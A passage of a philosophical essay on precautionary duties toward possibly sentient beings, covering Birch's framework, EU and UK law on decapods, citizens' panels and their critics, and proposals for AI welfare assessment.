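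Birch's duty covers a case that Steel's norm seems to miss. Suppose a ministry has a fixed policy of never protecting invertebrates. Uncertainty does not paralyse this policy, because it requires the same decision whatever the evidence. But the ministry never asks which precautions would be proportionate, so it breaches Birch's duty every time it makes a decision that puts crabs at risk.

### How the duty avoids both objections

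Because the precautionary duty doesn't forbid any option, it cannot paralyse a government by forbidding all of them. In Klein's cancer case, the duty requires a government to consider both the decapods and the patients. The government can then restrict the research, regulate it or leave it alone.

The duty is not cost-benefit analysis either, because an official can breach it while choosing what a cost-benefit analyst would recommend. In the earlier example, crabs have only a 3 per cent chance of being sentient, so stunning them is not worth the cost. One minister studies the evidence, looks for cheaper precautions, finds none and decides against a stunning rule. Another refuses to read the evidence and says she will act when scientists are certain. Both leave live boiling legal, which has the highest expected value, but the second minister has been negligent.

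Premise 5 of the dilemma is therefore false, because the duty to consider differs from cost-benefit analysis even though it can't forbid the option with the highest expected value.

However, the procedural reading separates precaution only from cost-benefit analysis that requires proof before it starts, not from expected-value reasoning done promptly and with guesses. Ng would never breach Steel's norm, because he is willing to act on a very rough probability. A government could also satisfy Birch's duty by calculating expected values for every sentience candidate its decisions affected, as long as it counted the result as its judgement of proportionality and did not wait for better figures.

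### Can officials consider the question and do nothing?

An obvious objection is that such a duty is trivial, because a ministry could satisfy it by commissioning a paper on crabs, holding a meeting about it and carrying on as before. Birch accepts that doing nothing may be the proportionate response, and he calls his principles "very thin". He kept them thin so that Jains, Kantians, utilitarians and defenders of animal research could all accept them, and he expects to lose some of these people with every constraint he adds.

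But Birch requires officials to do more than hold a meeting. His first principle counts suffering as gratuitous if the precautions against it are less than proportionate, and someone who sees a realistic risk and refuses to take proportionate steps is reckless. Officials may therefore do nothing only if no precaution would be proportionate. This rules out the most cynical way of complying, but the duty is only as demanding as the judgement of proportionality. An official who gives crabs almost no weight can believe she has considered them carefully and still conclude that even stunning them would be disproportionate.

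In other cases, asking the question would be enough to change what people do. Kate Bainbridge was 26 when inflammation of her brain and spinal cord left her unresponsive for around five months. Her clinicians presumed that she was unconscious, so nobody explained her breathing tube or feeding tube to her. Once she could communicate again, she said that having her airway suctioned had been frightening and painful, and that she had wondered why she did not eat. The only obstacle to explaining the feeding tube was the presumption that she was unconscious, since an explanation would have taken almost no effort and required no difficult comparison of harms.

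Steel answers the charge of triviality by arguing that people do use uncertainty to block precautions, so a norm against this makes a difference. Munthe (2015), in *Precaution, Bioethics and Normative Justification*, a review of Steel's book, agrees that the norm is not trivial, since it conflicts with serious proposals about how societies should manage risk, but objects that Steel gives it no ethical foundation. Steel argues from history, citing many cases in which too little precaution led to severe harm and relatively few in which too much held back a useful technology. Munthe replies that this assumes what it is meant to prove. He argues that someone first has to show that the harms were mistakes worth correcting, and that it is highly uncertain whether following the norm would have improved matters.

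Birch can meet the first part of this complaint in the case of sentience. He starts from the duty to avoid causing gratuitous suffering, not from the general wisdom of precaution. He thinks every reasonable ethical or religious view accepts this duty, and he asks how to honour it when nobody knows which beings can suffer. Someone could reject precautionary principles about chemicals and the climate and still accept this one. Whether the duty would change what governments do is a factual question, and the treatment of decapods provides some evidence.

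### How the European Union left out decapods

In 2003, a technical working group advised on revising the EU's 1986 directive on laboratory animals. As Birch recounts, one of its sub-groups proposed an annex of protected invertebrates. Including a species would require sound scientific evidence that it was sentient, but the experts assessing it would be "applying the precautionary principle". Two years later, a panel at the European food safety agency recommended protecting decapods, mainly because of the experiments with morphine in crabs. The 2008 draft directive followed this advice.

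Biomedical researchers objected fiercely, especially in Britain. After negotiations between the European Commission and the member states, decapods were dropped from the text. The 2010 directive extended protection to octopuses and their relatives, and to lampreys and hagfish.

One of the objections was exactly what Steel's norm is meant to exclude. Leszek Borysiewicz, then head of Britain's Medical Research Council, told a House of Lords committee that the evidence of sentience was "very limited indeed" and that sentience was very hard to prove or disprove in some of these animals. But he said his main reason was that researchers would have less incentive to switch from fish to decapods if both needed as much paperwork. Researchers are supposed to replace vertebrates with other animals or methods where they can, for example by using decapods instead of fish to test whether a chemical harms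 marine life.

The bioscience sector also argued that more bureaucracy would not improve the animals' welfare and would make European science less competitive. Neither argument depends on doubt about sentience, so an official who believes that crabs probably feel pain could still find both persuasive.

Birch thinks all three arguments fail. He argues that lighter reporting rules for decapods would preserve the incentive to use them instead of fish, and that if scientists' good intentions made regulation pointless, they would make it pointless for mice too. He compares the effect on competition to the economic cost of cutting carbon emissions, which governments should keep low but not treat as a reason to do nothing. These replies are sensible, but they are about costs and the design of rules. Even if everyone involved had obeyed Steel's norm, the member states could still have left decapods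 out.

The norm is more relevant to the following years. In 2011, Barr and Elwood cast doubt on the morphine experiments. By then Elwood's laboratory had published its results on hermit crabs, and in 2013 it reported that shore crabs learn to avoid places where they have received shocks. When Birch surveyed the situation in 2017, neither the EU nor Britain had responded to the newer evidence. He describes a systemic problem in which the evidence is always tentative and governments use this as a reason to postpone the question. Ministers could simply not return to the subject, without having to argue that crabs did not matter. The requirement to reach a decision, and to revisit it when significant new evidence appears, is meant to prevent this kind of neglect.

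The Lisbon Treaty, by contrast, supports the charge of triviality, because a duty to have regard achieves little if nobody has to show how they met it. The treaty, in force since December 2009, requires the EU and its member states to "pay full regard to the welfare requirements of animals" because animals are sentient beings. Birch notes that the natural reading covers all animals. The EU therefore already had this general duty when it adopted a directive that left out decapods, and it went on deciding case by case which animals each law would cover.

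### The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022

Britain replaced the treaty article with the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act, which Parliament passed in April 2022. The Act is also procedural, but it provides for someone to do the checking. The government's original bill covered only vertebrates. Ministers added decapods and cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses and squid) after Birch's review, which drew on over 300 scientific studies, according to the LSE.

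The Act requires the Secretary of State to maintain an Animal Sentience Committee. The committee may examine any government policy, whether in draft or already in effect, and report on whether ministers are giving "all due regard" to how it might harm the welfare of animals as sentient beings. It can also recommend improvements. The Secretary of State must then lay a response before Parliament within three months.

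These obligations are weak. The committee chooses which policies to examine, and ministers can comply by explaining to Parliament why they reject its advice and intend to do nothing. The Act empowers the committee to say whether ministers have shown due regard, but does not directly require them to show it.

Even so, she would have to give her reasons in public. If she replied that nobody has proved that crabs feel pain, the committee and members of Parliament could point out that the Act already treats crabs as sentient. She would need a different argument, perhaps about cost, and others could check her figures. The Act does not specify how anyone should treat a crab, but it makes lack of proof, the excuse that Steel's norm forbids, much harder to use.

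The committee began work in 2023. The Act did not change what happens in kitchens and processing plants, because it regulates only ministers. In December 2025, in its animal welfare strategy for England, the government called live boiling an unacceptable way to kill decapods and promised guidance on which methods are acceptable. This is close to what Birch had proposed for debate, but it came more than three years after the Act, and guidance is weaker than an explicit ban. It is also hard to know how much the Act contributed, because the scientific evidence and pressure from campaigners might have led the government to the same position without it.

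### Procedural duties for AI developers

The best-known proposals for AI companies take the same form. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, including Birch, recommends three steps. Developers should acknowledge that AI welfare is an important and difficult issue, and make sure their language models do not dismiss it. They should start assessing their systems for evidence of consciousness and of robust agency, roughly the ability to pursue one's own goals. They should also prepare policies for treating AI systems with an appropriate level of moral concern. A company could take all three steps, conclude that its existing practices were appropriate, and continue to run, retrain and delete its models as before.

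Sentience is harder to assess in AI systems than in crabs because of what Birch calls the gaming problem. A language model, unlike a crab, may have learned from its training text which behaviours scientists count as indicators of pain, and its developer can train it to claim or deny feelings. Birch recommends discounting any marker that a system or its designer may have gamed. He would look instead for signs that a system has developed the kind of internal organisation that some theories associate with consciousness, without anyone intending it to.

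A developer assessing its own models also has an interest in the result, as the bioscience sector did when it told legislators about decapods. Birch's licensing scheme, which is still only a proposal, would reduce the reliance on developers' goodwill. A company would need a licence if its work created even a small risk of producing a sentience candidate, whether or not it meant to. To get the licence, it would have to sign up to a code of good practice with rules on transparency, and help pay for writing the code if none existed. The licensing authority could then penalise a company that never considered whether its systems might be sentient, even if nobody could prove that they had suffered.

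Developers have so far acted voluntarily. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a research programme on "model welfare" in April 2025 and published a welfare assessment with a new model the following month. In August it let some of its models end persistently abusive conversations. In November it committed to preserving the weights (the learned numerical settings) of its publicly released models, and to interviewing models about their preferences before retiring them. It says it does not know whether its models have any moral status. These measures touch on all three of the recommended steps, but they cost the company little, and it can withdraw them.

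Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued in August 2025 that work on AI welfare is premature and dangerous, partly because it encourages people to believe that chatbots are conscious. His position does not clearly breach Birch's duty, which begins only once a system is a sentience candidate. If current models are not candidates, a company that declines to plan precautions for them is not negligent in Birch's sense. But if it also refuses to investigate, it may not notice when a later model qualifies.

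### A trait of character

Knutsson and Munthe (2017), in *A Virtue of Precaution Regarding the Moral Status of Animals*, move further away from telling people which option to choose. They still think that uncertainty about sentience can justify particular actions when these require little sacrifice. For example, a biology teacher can have students anaesthetise insects with cold or carbon dioxide before dissecting them, which takes a few minutes. Someone buying a tie can choose a synthetic one over silk.

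They find it much harder to justify costly actions in this way. For example, the writer Brian Tomasik has suggested that people convert their lawns to gravel to reduce insect suffering. It is unclear whether insects suffer, how much, and how to compare their suffering with other things people value. Interfering with populations of small animals also has effects that are hard to predict. Acting also has what Munthe calls the price of precaution, which is everything else people could have done with the same time and money, including taking other precautions. Deciding what to do takes time too.

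Knutsson and Munthe argue that if there are good scientific reasons to think that certain beings can suffer, a decent person is disposed to notice those beings and to consider their possible interests when these are at stake. There are such reasons for some fish and invertebrates, and people's choices sometimes affect these animals, so a decent person has them on her "moral radar". She may still walk in the forest, but it will matter to her that she might be stepping on creatures that can suffer. Knutsson and Munthe think that Aristotelians, followers of Hume and consequentialists could all regard this disposition as a virtue.

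Like Birch's duty, the trait forbids no option and is not a calculation of costs and benefits. It also helps with a weakness of the duty. An official can consider crabs just so she can say she did, but someone with the trait would not treat the question as a formality.

The charge of triviality applies more strongly to the trait, which requires no particular act, or even a decision by a given date. Knutsson and Munthe reply that most people do not notice insects or crustaceans in this way, and that starting to would be a considerable psychological change. They expect this change to affect behaviour over time, though they admit the effects are indeterminate. This may be enough for an account of good character, but is of limited use to a government. A committee can check whether a minister considered the evidence about crabs before a decision, but it would struggle to check whether she is disposed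 to notice them. Knutsson and Munthe present the trait as a complement to principles about action, and a government would still need those principles to hold officials or companies to account.

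## Leaving proportionality to public deliberation

A committee can check whether a minister considered the evidence about crabs, but somebody still has to decide what response would be proportionate. The third principle of Birch's 2024 framework holds that "assessments of proportionality should be informed, democratic, and inclusive", and that people should revisit their decisions "periodically and whenever significant new evidence emerges". An informed decision uses the latest science. An inclusive one represents every interest at stake, so a discussion of crab slaughter would need people from the industry, as well as animal welfare experts or organisations to speak for the crabs. A democratic one is connected to the institutions that give laws their authority.

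The principle doesn't prescribe a particular institution, but Birch recommends citizens' panels. He formed a good opinion of them in 2021 and 2022, when he took part in public dialogues on genome editing for the Nuffield Council on Bioethics. A polling company chose members of the public to represent the wider population, and he answered their questions. He had worried about "expertise laundering", in which experts feed their own opinions to a panel and get them back as the will of the people. But the members deferred to the experts about science and often disagreed with them about values. For example, they saw that editing animals to resist disease might reinforce a trend towards intensive farming that ought to be reversed. Soon afterwards, the Council's expert report called intensive farming "entrenched" and treated this as a reason to consider changing the animals instead of the farms.

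This is encouraging, but it is one participant's impression, and the members were advising an ethics council rather than deciding on a law that would cost anyone money.

### Who sits on the panel and what it decides

Birch would have a panel of experts decide whether crabs are sentience candidates, and the citizens would decide only what to do about it. He wants at least 150 citizens, chosen at random but in proportions that match the wider population. They would hear the evidence together, split into groups of 10 to 25 to discuss it, then come back together to vote.

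The panel would first decide whether to add members from groups that the decision would severely affect. A panel on the care of unresponsive patients might add patients' relatives and people who have recovered. A panel on crabs could add representatives of animal interests. Birch would not make these additions compulsory, because he wants the public to have confidence in the results and thinks people must choose for themselves to widen their concern.

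As the panel worked through the PARC tests, experts would supply facts and citizens would make the value judgements. Experts might estimate how much suffering stunning would prevent and what it would cost. The citizens would then decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable, and whether the cost was justifiable to the fishmongers who would pay it. Birch thinks people without specialist knowledge may be better at judging this, since those who bear the costs usually lack such knowledge too and must be able to understand the justification.

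The panel would only make recommendations, which elected representatives could implement, amend or overturn. Birch thinks the representatives would usually have good reason to accept them, but he makes an exception for recommendations that conflict with a government's core policies. If, for example, a panel recommended a moratorium on AI and the government had won an election promising to invest in AI, he would support a referendum as a last resort.

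### Why not leave it to experts, politicians or a formula?

Birch favours panels mainly to avoid what he calls the "tyranny of expert values". In March 2020, epidemiologists advised the British government to close schools in response to COVID-19. They assumed that a shortage of intensive care beds would be worse than the harm to children. Birch objects that a small group of scientists made this judgement with no democratic scrutiny, though he doesn't claim it was wrong. He thinks replacing the scientists with ethicists would not help, because ethicists have no special knowledge of how much weight each value deserves.

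A formula can hide the same problem. Some of Birch's colleagues at the LSE favour measuring policies in WELLBYs, or well-being adjusted life-years. Birch objects that anyone who counts only how good or bad people feel has already taken a side in a dispute about values. To include animals, an analyst would also have to decide how many human WELLBYs a dog's WELLBY is worth.

Politicians are accountable to voters, but election campaigns concentrate on matters such as tax and public spending, and parties have little incentive to protect beings that can't vote. Referendums avoid party politics, but governments can't easily hold another whenever scientists publish new evidence. Birch still suspects that welfare protection for AI may eventually need a referendum, because the consequences for society would be so great.

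Panels seem to avoid the dilemma because they replace both a fixed prohibition and a formula. Birch describes his proposal as "a procedure, not a decision rule", so it doesn't determine in advance whether suffering or cost should take priority. He hopes a panel will reach the decision that the whole of society would have reached with the same information and time to discuss it. Two people who disagree about how much a crab's suffering matters might then both accept the result.

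### Size, agenda, technical difficulty and repetition

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong doubt that panels can be both representative and well informed. They find it hard to see how 150 to 450 people could all speak and reply to each other without taking a very long time. Splitting the panel into small groups largely solves this problem. But as Birch acknowledges, if only one or two members belong to an affected minority, most of the groups will discuss the issue without them. Co-opting more members from the minority would help.

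Panels of this size can also misrepresent public opinion when it is closely divided. Suppose 52 per cent of the population would support compulsory stunning after hearing the evidence. A simple random sample of 150 people would still have about a 28 per cent chance of containing a majority against it, compared with about 10 per cent for a sample of 1,000. A government should therefore be much more confident in a panel that votes 110 to 40 than in one that votes 78 to 72.

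Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong also ask who would set the agenda. A panel has time for only a few options, and if experts choose them, this crucial step isn't democratic. Birch found evidence of this in Climate Assembly UK, a citizens' assembly on climate policy that reported in 2020. Experts drew up a short list of proposals in each policy area, and the members discussed them and voted. As far as he can tell, the experts left out the Green Party's plan, which included a carbon tax of £500 per tonne by 2030 and a universal basic income. Broader options are more inclusive but less useful. For example, 99 per cent of the assembly supported "forests and better forest management", but this didn't help anyone choose between the Conservatives' proposal to plant 30 million trees a year and Labour's to plant 100 million.

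Birch's solution is to publish the shortlist well before the panel meets and let interested groups force the panel to consider other feasible options. This would prevent experts from quietly excluding a popular proposal, but somebody would still have to judge which options were feasible. Crabs would also depend on campaigners to propose options for them, while the food industry could propose its own.

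Experts would also influence the agenda by deciding which beings are sentience candidates. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong quote Birch's admission that his classification of insects is a "judgment call" on which "different expert panels could easily come to different views". That judgement depends partly on whether it would be irresponsible to ignore the possibility that insects are sentient, which is a question about values. If the experts decided that ignoring it was acceptable, the citizens might never discuss insects. Birch's procedure therefore leaves some of the tyranny of expert values in place.

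Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong think that most people would need to study for a long time to understand the disputes about consciousness in animals and AI. Birch replies that citizens don't have to settle these disputes, only to contribute what they know about human experiences, needs and priorities. He quotes W. E. B. Du Bois's remark that "only the sufferer knows his sufferings". This knowledge would help a panel understand what fishmongers or patients stand to lose, but not what a crab feels in boiling water. Birch points out that experts don't know what it feels like to be such a being either, which is a good reason not to exclude citizens, though citizens still lack that knowledge.

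Each policy and each sentience candidate would need its own panel, which would have to meet again when significant new evidence appeared. A six-day panel of 150 people takes 900 days of citizens' time, not counting the experts' time. This seems feasible for a few important decisions, such as whether to allow insect farming, but not for every species and every new AI system. For smaller decisions, Birch suggests that universities or funding bodies run their own panels, or that small boards with some lay members apply the PARC tests. A chef without time for either could ask herself whether she could justify her kitchen's rules to a panel. Birch calls this imagined panel a "poor substitute", because only real conversations prevent experts from imposing their values.

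Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong concede that the obvious alternatives are also unappealing, and they see no clear solution. Their practical objections are good reasons to use panels sparingly, but don't show that ministers or scientists would do better alone.

### Bias towards human interests

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong's other main objection would apply even if panels worked perfectly. They expect panels of people to respect tradition and protect established human interests, which conflicts with erring on the side of protecting animals. Panels may co-opt representatives of animals but don't have to, and Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong doubt that doing so would be enough.

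Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong imagine giving each species seats according to its probability of sentience, its degree of sentience and its population. If there is a 10 per cent chance that insects have one-millionth of human sentience, insects would get about a hundred seats for every human seat, so only one or two members of a panel of 150 would represent people. Hardly anyone would accept this arrangement, but they point out that nothing in the framework obviously justifies giving humans far more seats than that. Birch answers that a society of humans has to start from where it is. This explains why people would trust a panel of humans, but it doesn't show that the panel would treat insects fairly.

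Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong complain that the standards of proportionality are "undertheorized and left to committee". An ordinary panel would never agree to raze London for the sake of its animals, but a panel with seats for every sentient species might, and the framework doesn't determine which would be right. They consider the reply that people matter more because of their sophisticated psychological capacities. But future AI systems might have even greater capacities, and people might then have to sacrifice major interests to spare those systems modest harms. They find it suspiciously self-serving to claim that there is a threshold of moral status just below humans and no higher one.

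To remove human bias, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong imagine an alien visitor who knows human science and ethics, balances the interests of every being on Earth that might be sentient, and errs towards over-attribution. They also describe a philosopher called Birch+, who accepts Birch's principles but concludes that panels run by humans would violate them in practice. Birch+ recommends giving human interests much lower priority. They suspect the real Birch would not want this, but think Birch+ may have the better argument. They add that people who refuse to demote humanity could reject the principles instead.

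Birch's principles do not clearly lead to Birch+. The first two require proportionate precautions but do not specify which precautions are proportionate. Showing that a panel had violated them would require a separate standard, such as giving equal suffering equal weight in every species and multiplying that weight by the probability of sentience. The radical conclusion would depend on this added standard.

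But Birch can't say that a precaution is proportionate whenever a panel says it is, because then a panel could never be mistaken, even if it approved of boiling crabs alive to save a few pence. He also gives his own reasons for thinking that a ban on octopus farming would be proportionate, and a panel could presumably fail to appreciate them.

### Does consensus favour the least demanding view?

Adenitire, a legal scholar, thinks the search for consensus may lower the standard of protection before any panel meets. The standard may fall further because Birch counts as reasonable some academic views on which animals have no moral status.

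This objection applies more to the principles than to the panels. Birch wants everyone to agree that people should avoid causing gratuitous suffering, but a panel can decide by majority vote. If 30 of 150 members thought crabs had no moral status, the other 120 could still recommend compulsory stunning. The starting point could still influence the discussion, though, because members who begin by asking how to reduce suffering on farms may never ask whether animals have a right not to be farmed.

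Adenitire thinks a rights-based approach would protect animals more robustly, though he admits that governments are less likely to adopt it. Rights could protect animals from the decisions of a panel's majority, much as the first PARC test protects people from torture and slavery. *Animal Sentience*, which published the commentaries on Birch's précis, lists no reply from Birch to Adenitire, but Birch has discussed rights for insects elsewhere.

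In an exchange about Gandhi's ethics, the philosopher Angie Pepper argued that even a robust right may sometimes give way to a substantial human interest. Birch (2026) replies in *How to Live Nonviolently in a Large Sentient World* that a single insect almost never threatens such an interest. One aphid does hardly any damage to a crop, so a farmer who kills it because of the damage that all aphids do together is not treating it as an individual with a right to life. If Birch is right, robust rights for insects would forbid most pest control. A government that also had a duty to secure its people's food could face the sort of paralysis that critics attribute to strong precaution. Rights for octopuses would be much less disruptive, because people don't have to kill octopuses to protect crops.

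### Legitimacy and correctness

These objections concern two things that people might want from a panel, legitimate decisions and correct ones. A decision is legitimate if people who disagree with it should still accept it because of how the panel reached it. It is correct if the precaution really is proportionate. A panel could make a legitimate decision that was wrong, just as a jury can follow every rule and still convict an innocent person.

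The philosopher Cristina Lafont disputes the legitimacy of panels. She objects that people outside a panel have not heard its evidence or taken part in its discussions, so they would have to defer to its decision without understanding the reasons for it. She imagines a panel that becomes convinced that the law should require veganism while most of the public remains unconvinced. Birch agrees that nobody should have to defer to the panel in that case. He would use panels only where people already agree that proportionate steps are appropriate but disagree about which steps to take. This is a reasonable answer, but it gives a panel less authority the further its recommendation departs from current practice. For example, a panel could legitimately decide how crabs should be slaughtered, but probably not whether fishing should end.

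The philosopher Leonard Dung (2023) argues in *How to deal with risks of AI suffering* that a human vote can't legitimise making AI systems suffer. Democratic decisions have authority partly because people have a right to govern themselves, but if AI systems can suffer, they are the main beings at risk, and they take no part in the decision. A panel can give fishmongers a reason to accept the cost of stunning crabs, but crabs take no part in the panel either, so its decision can't legitimise boiling them. As far as the crabs are concerned, a panel is justified only if it makes better decisions than the alternatives.

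The dilemma is mostly about what standard makes an option forbidden, and whether that standard differs from expected value. Deliberation is a different procedure from cost-benefit analysis, but each panel member still needs some way to decide how to vote.

In case 2, protecting the animals costs more than the expected harm it prevents. A panel member who compares expected harm with cost will vote against protection. One who gives bad outcomes extra weight may vote for it. One who rejects every option with a credible risk of serious harm will vote for it unless the precaution also has such a risk, in which case she will reject both options. The third principle allows all three ways of voting, so it moves the dilemma from the government to the members of the panel.

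Voting can still prevent some deadlocks. Suppose the panel's members disagree about how much crabs matter, and 50 members favour each of three options for crab slaughter: leaving the law alone, requiring stunning, or banning the sale of crabs. Leaving the law alone fails the adequacy test, because 100 members think it does too little. The ban fails the test of reasonable necessity, because 100 members think it goes too far. Stunning passes both tests by 100 votes to 50, so the panel reaches a decision.

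But a panel can also reject every option. Suppose a panel of 150 has only two options for research on fruit flies. Eighty members think unregulated research is too risky for the flies, and 80 think the proposed regulation costs more than is reasonably necessary. Both options fail, and at least ten members must have voted against both, perhaps because they wanted a lighter rule that wasn't on the shortlist. Under the second principle, people ought to reach a decision, so elected representatives would have to choose, and the research would continue unregulated until they did.

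Birch might question whether there is a correct answer for the panel to find. He leans towards the view that there are no objective ethical facts, and is drawn to Bernard Williams's suggestion that ethical discussion aims at confidence in shared values rather than knowledge. On this view, legitimacy may be the most we can ask of a panel. But its members still have to give each other reasons for spending more or less on crabs, and they can't cite the fact that the panel will decide as one of those reasons.

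### Combining deliberation with expected value

Dung proposes using deliberation only to estimate the probability of sentience, and then using expected value to choose what to do. The deliberators would be mainly scientific experts with different specialities and theories. They would discuss how likely a given AI system is to be sentient and explain what their estimates depend on, such as the system's behaviour or general intelligence. Other people could then check these reasons, and if an expert had misunderstood how intelligent the system was, they could give that expert's estimate less weight or try to correct it.

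The next step would be to multiply each system's interests by the agreed probability that it is sentient, then rank possible actions by how much expected suffering each would prevent. Suppose the experts give one system a 2 per cent chance of being sentient and another a 0.1 per cent chance. If sentient, the first would suffer 1,000 units of harm and the second 100,000. The expected harm is 20 units for the first and 100 for the second, so the second has priority. If the best action is infeasible, as Dung thinks halting all AI research would be, a government can move down the list to a feasible one.

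Dung prefers this proposal to treating every possibly sentient system as sentient, which might rule out much of AI research. The proposal also avoids general paralysis, because it ranks the options instead of forbidding them. But it does so by becoming a form of cost-benefit analysis, since expected value determines the choice.

The proposal also leaves out the disagreement that Birch wanted citizens to settle. Experts may agree that a system has a 2 per cent chance of being sentient and still disagree about how much medical progress people should give up to protect it. Settling that disagreement requires comparing the system's possible suffering with the loss to patients, and scientists have no special authority to do that.

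A government could ask experts for the probabilities and a citizens' panel for the relative importance of each kind of harm. If it then added up the harms, weighted by probability and importance, it would be doing cost-benefit analysis with importance weights chosen by the public. If the panel could reject the result, as Birch would allow, the panel would still have to justify any extra burden to the people who bore it.
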